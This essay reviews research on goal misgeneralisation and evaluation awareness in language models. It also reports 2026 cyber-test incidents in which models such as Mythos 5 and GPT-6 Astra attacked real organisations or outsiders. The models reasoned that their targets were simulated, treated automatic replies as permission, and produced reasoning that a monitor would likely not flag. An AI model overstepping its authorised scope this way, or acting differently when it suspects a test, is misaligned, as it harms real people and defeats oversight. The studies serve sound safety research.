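The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, although it fits the definition less well than the coin experiment does. The CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level, but an agent stuck against a wall isn't clearly pursuing anything. Describing this agent's rules is more informative than calling "follow the wall" its goal.

Readable policies can also perform worse than neural networks. In a simulated Moon landing, the tree averaged −57 points and a neural network averaged 241. The trees in the grid were easy to read partly because their inputs were meaningful, such as whether a square contained lava. A tree whose inputs were single pixels would be much harder to interpret, and Marton notes that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text.

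### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model with about 20 billion parameters. They used the model without further training. They described a grid to it in text, told it to reach a goal square, and let it choose one move at a time.

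In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

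The model seems to treat a key as worth having even when its instructions give the key no purpose. This tendency may come from its training text, since keys are usually useful in stories and games, but the experiment can't confirm this. Researchers know exactly what each maze agent trained on, but nobody can list everything that shaped how a language model treats keys. The 67.3% figure is also hard to interpret precisely because the model might have taken that path for another reason. Counting how often it took the same path when there was no key would settle this.

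### Consistent choices and internal goals

Brown and Young's scores describe what an agent does, and a very simple mechanism could produce them. Suppose an agent moves towards whichever object most strongly activates a filter for diagonal lines. It would consistently choose crosses over rings, and one score per object would predict its choices well, but it would not represent a future state that it was trying to bring about. Scores can also reflect how easily an agent sees an object. If a line disappears from half the images, the agent will reach it less often, however strongly it prefers lines.

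Arghal and colleagues give two more reasons why behaviour alone can't establish what an agent's goal is. An agent may fail to reach an object because it lacks the ability, and agents with different goals may behave identically when the same actions serve both goals. So they also trained probes on the language model's representations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the moves alone, but the model may not act on the information the probes recover, as in the calculator experiments.

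The maze experiments are good evidence that goal misgeneralisation can occur, that early training can have lasting effects, and that the random seed can change what an agent pursues. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in large language models, because Brown and Young used small networks with random starting weights, one training algorithm and at most two goals. A large language model first learns from a huge amount of text and then goes through several kinds of further training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody can afford to retrain such a model hundreds of times, so a finding about one model might not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed.

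Goals can also be ambiguous outside mazes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. It could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, both goals earn full reward. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the engineer would reward the wrong answer. Selecting more of these examples, as minimax-regret training does, would not help unless someone else could label them correctly. Developers could plant errors in the code, but those may differ from the errors that nobody has found.

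## Probes and incident reports on telling tests from reality

Developers who plant errors in code to test a model assume that it will treat them like real ones. The assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use, a capacity called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that this can distort a test in either direction. A model may behave better when it detects a check on its behaviour, or worse when it detects a simulation with nothing real at stake. A model can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems that they took for parts of an exercise.

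### What probes find in open models

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to find out whether the model represents the difference between tests and real use. Their main probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a simple rule based on prompt length. They chose the probe's layer by its score on the same prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat inflated.

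They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests and between 81% and 100% in the other three. If a model acts on this distinction, its honesty in such tests may not carry over to real use.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what models represent with what they write. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task and style. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tested the probes on messages from real users and prompts from an honesty benchmark. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but it was below chance at some layers.

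Each model also answered 1,000 of the honesty prompts three times. GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model had noticed a test) to 3 (a response adapted to the test). The researchers then steered four of the models towards the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction and measured how much the average rating rose.

| Model | Responses with any sign of awareness | Explicit awareness (2 or 3) | Largest rise from steering |
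|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.17% | about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.10% | irregular, many empty responses |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.20% | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.13% | about 0.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.10% | not tested |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.07% | not tested |

The models' responses rarely mentioned testing, although their representations distinguished tests from real use. The probe's score for a prompt also hardly predicted the rating of the response. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. A response that doesn't mention testing is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't represent the prompt as a test.

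Steering made the models write about testing more often, but this doesn't show that they would treat a task differently. The steering direction comes from prompts that name an evaluator, so adding it may just make words about evaluation more likely.

Heidari and colleagues also followed the two Olmo models through training. The distinction was present before the models had learned to follow instructions and became clearer after the first round of training on example answers. Later rounds hardly changed its direction.

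### Testing as such, or the style of tests

Test prompts tend to share a format, often multiple-choice questions or neatly worded sums, while real users write more loosely. A probe trained to tell test prompts from real ones can score well by detecting that format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four sets of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (testing or real use) and format (benchmark or chat). Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, and a second probe on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

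| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat-style lines from a benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' chat messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to respond to the rigid template rather than to formal language. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on it.

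Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose if its training data separate purpose from format. The evidence is weaker here, because the second probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources. A language model had rewritten the users' messages, and the chat-style lines were only the openings of dialogues and didn't include the test's task. The probe could therefore have done well by recognising the rewriter's wording and the dialogues' style.

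In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, 35 of which were included in the parts on probes and harmful requests. They first asked each model whether chat transcripts came from tests or real use. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

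On Devbunova's prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, which suggests that it had relied on format.

The probes in the survey were more robust to rewording than the models' own answers. When Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from another dataset, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original wording still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Some difference in the representations therefore remains after rewording. It may reflect the prompts' subject matter, which rewording preserves, rather than the difference between testing and real use.

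When models judge whether a transcript comes from a test, their judgements can also depend on which model wrote it. Li and colleagues had 12 models judge 746 transcripts, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. But in a separate comparison of transcripts that all came from real use, the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

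These cues are like the grass behind the cows, which helps a classifier only as long as it appears with the label. A model can mistake a real situation for a test if it looks like one, and can mistake a test for real use if the usual cues are missing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones.

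### Whether the distinction affects behaviour

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without added sentences about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. If models simply behaved better under test, only the mention of a grader should have lowered compliance. Perhaps both additions made the request seem more serious.

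Steering gave a clearer result in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers steered three of its layers towards "real use", the rate of harmful answers fell by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "test" raised it by the same amount. Random directions didn't have this effect. In this model, then, representing a situation as a test makes harmful answers more likely.

Nguyen and colleagues had less success with steering. They told their Llama model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being in real use recovered 83%. Among the directions they tried from a sparse autoencoder, one associated with Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, close to the best result for any of them, so a direction can recover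 accuracy without being related to testing.

### Real systems in Anthropic's evaluations

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find hidden text. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the environments.

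Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, each with a different model.

| Model | Signs that the target was real | How the model interpreted them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company shared the fictional target's name, and its live systems held real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but in two reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
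| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry required outside accounts, and automated scanners installed the model's code | Wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | A server sat in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise | At first took the server for part of the exercise, then concluded that it was real | Stopped, after it had broken in |

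Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. It first got past several obstacles that Anthropic thinks would probably have alerted a person that the registry was real. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the registry was fake because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and because it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When the scanners installed its code, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

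Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had followed their task under a false but arguably reasonable belief. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. But it concludes that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings.

### What six runs in 141,006 can show

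Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but models may attack the real systems they come across more often than that, because many of the runs may never have brought a model near one. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model reached a real system and had to decide what to do. Anthropic reports only the cases that ended in unauthorised access, so we can't tell how often a model reached a real system and left it alone.

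The details also come from Anthropic, whose models were involved, although it was arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incidents aren't a controlled comparison, because the newest of the three models, the only one to stop, faced a different exercise and different evidence. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

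In probe studies, unlike in incident reports, researchers choose the prompts, so they can change one feature at a time and repeat the measurement. But the studies of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other open models mostly used short prompts, and none of those models were involved in the incidents. Probes also can't show what a model would do after many failed attempts at a hard task, which is when the incidents happened.

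The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, or 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The software developer Simon Willison, quoting AISI's report, notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a false statement about access can't explain these cases in the same way.

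### Authorised and unauthorised targets

An agent also has to distinguish targets it may attack from targets it may not, which is separate from telling a test from reality. A company might authorise an attack on its own live network, while a simulation might include outsiders who are off limits.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how often three OpenAI models attacked outsiders without being asked. The researchers, who work with AISI, used 100 scenarios in which a model faced a hard security exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another language model simulated everything outside the exercise, so the tested models could do no real harm. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's filters against such behaviour.

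GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but it faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could complete an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

The researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early tests. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on a gap in the instructions, but an explicit rule didn't stop it completely.

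Without the added line, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs on these ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. In some of those runs, it had already written that the reply was probably automatic.

The rates depend heavily on which scenarios are tested. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be correct, because AISI chose difficult situations that were likely to produce the behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI was also testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026. The September rates may not apply to that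 model.

Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as the main limitation of their study. They think it may have driven some of Astra's attacks, since an agent that correctly detects a simulation has less reason to spare the people in it. This is only weakly reassuring, because in the July incidents Mythos 5 also concluded that its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

### A replay of the AISI incident

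In November 2026, AISI published an experiment that combines some of the realism of an incident with the control of a laboratory study. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a July run in which Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a real software project and restarted it just before the attack, with the outside world simulated. Long runs rely on summaries of earlier work, and the researchers edited the summary for this run to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

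After about four such additions of evidence that the situation was real, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With an added section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

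Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and some of its arguments were plainly invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model.

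The replay has its own weakness, since the maintainer really was simulated this time. A model that detected this could have attacked without contradicting the evidence, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay.

### False instruction, misplaced boundary or bent reasoning

To help separate the possible explanations, suppose an agent gains 1 point by attacking a simulated target and loses 100 by attacking a real one. If the target is real with probability p, attacking has an expected value of (1 − p) − 100p points, so the agent should attack only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%.

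Suppose also that prompts that describe the target as simulated are wrong once in 1,000 tests. Initially, p is 0.1%, and attacking is reasonable. The agent then sees something 50 times as likely in reality as in a simulation. The odds that the target is real rise from 1:999 to 50:999, so p is about 4.8%. The agent should now stop, even though the target is still probably simulated.

According to Anthropic, its false instruction gave the models good reason to start with a low p. This accounts well for the early part of all six runs and for the internal model stopping when the evidence changed. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real.

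A misplaced boundary fits the Opus 4.7 runs better, because the model's estimate changed but its action didn't. In two of the runs, it treated the company as a real but permitted target, so its error was about authorisation. The replay of Mythos 5 also fits a misplaced boundary, since the model's actions depended more on a stated prohibition than on evidence of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks.

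The third explanation is that the task biased the model's reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5's use of the date in the Anthropic incident is a good example. A real computer in 2026 also shows 2026, so the date shouldn't have changed p. Bringing p from 4.8% back below the threshold would take evidence about five times as likely in a simulation as in reality. Unfamiliar certificates might be some evidence of a simulation, since test networks often issue their own, but the model also had to discount all the signs of a working public registry.

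Motivated reasoning would produce errors that all favour finishing the task. However, a model that has learned to expect security exercises to be simulated would make errors in the same direction, even if the task had no influence on its judgment. Neither explanation fits well with the runs in which models attacked without considering harm. In those runs, the distinction between real and simulated people may have played no part in the decision, much as some models represented their need for a calculator but didn't call it.

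The explanation matters for oversight because accurate prompts and a closed network would be enough if a false instruction were the only problem. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a monitor it uses to review transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's run, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

Researchers could separate motivated reasoning from a general expectation of simulation by giving a model the same ambiguous signs in two tasks, one it can complete only if the target is simulated and one it can complete only if the target is real. A model that generally expects simulation should reach the same conclusion in both tasks, while a model engaged in motivated reasoning should reach whichever conclusion lets it complete the task.
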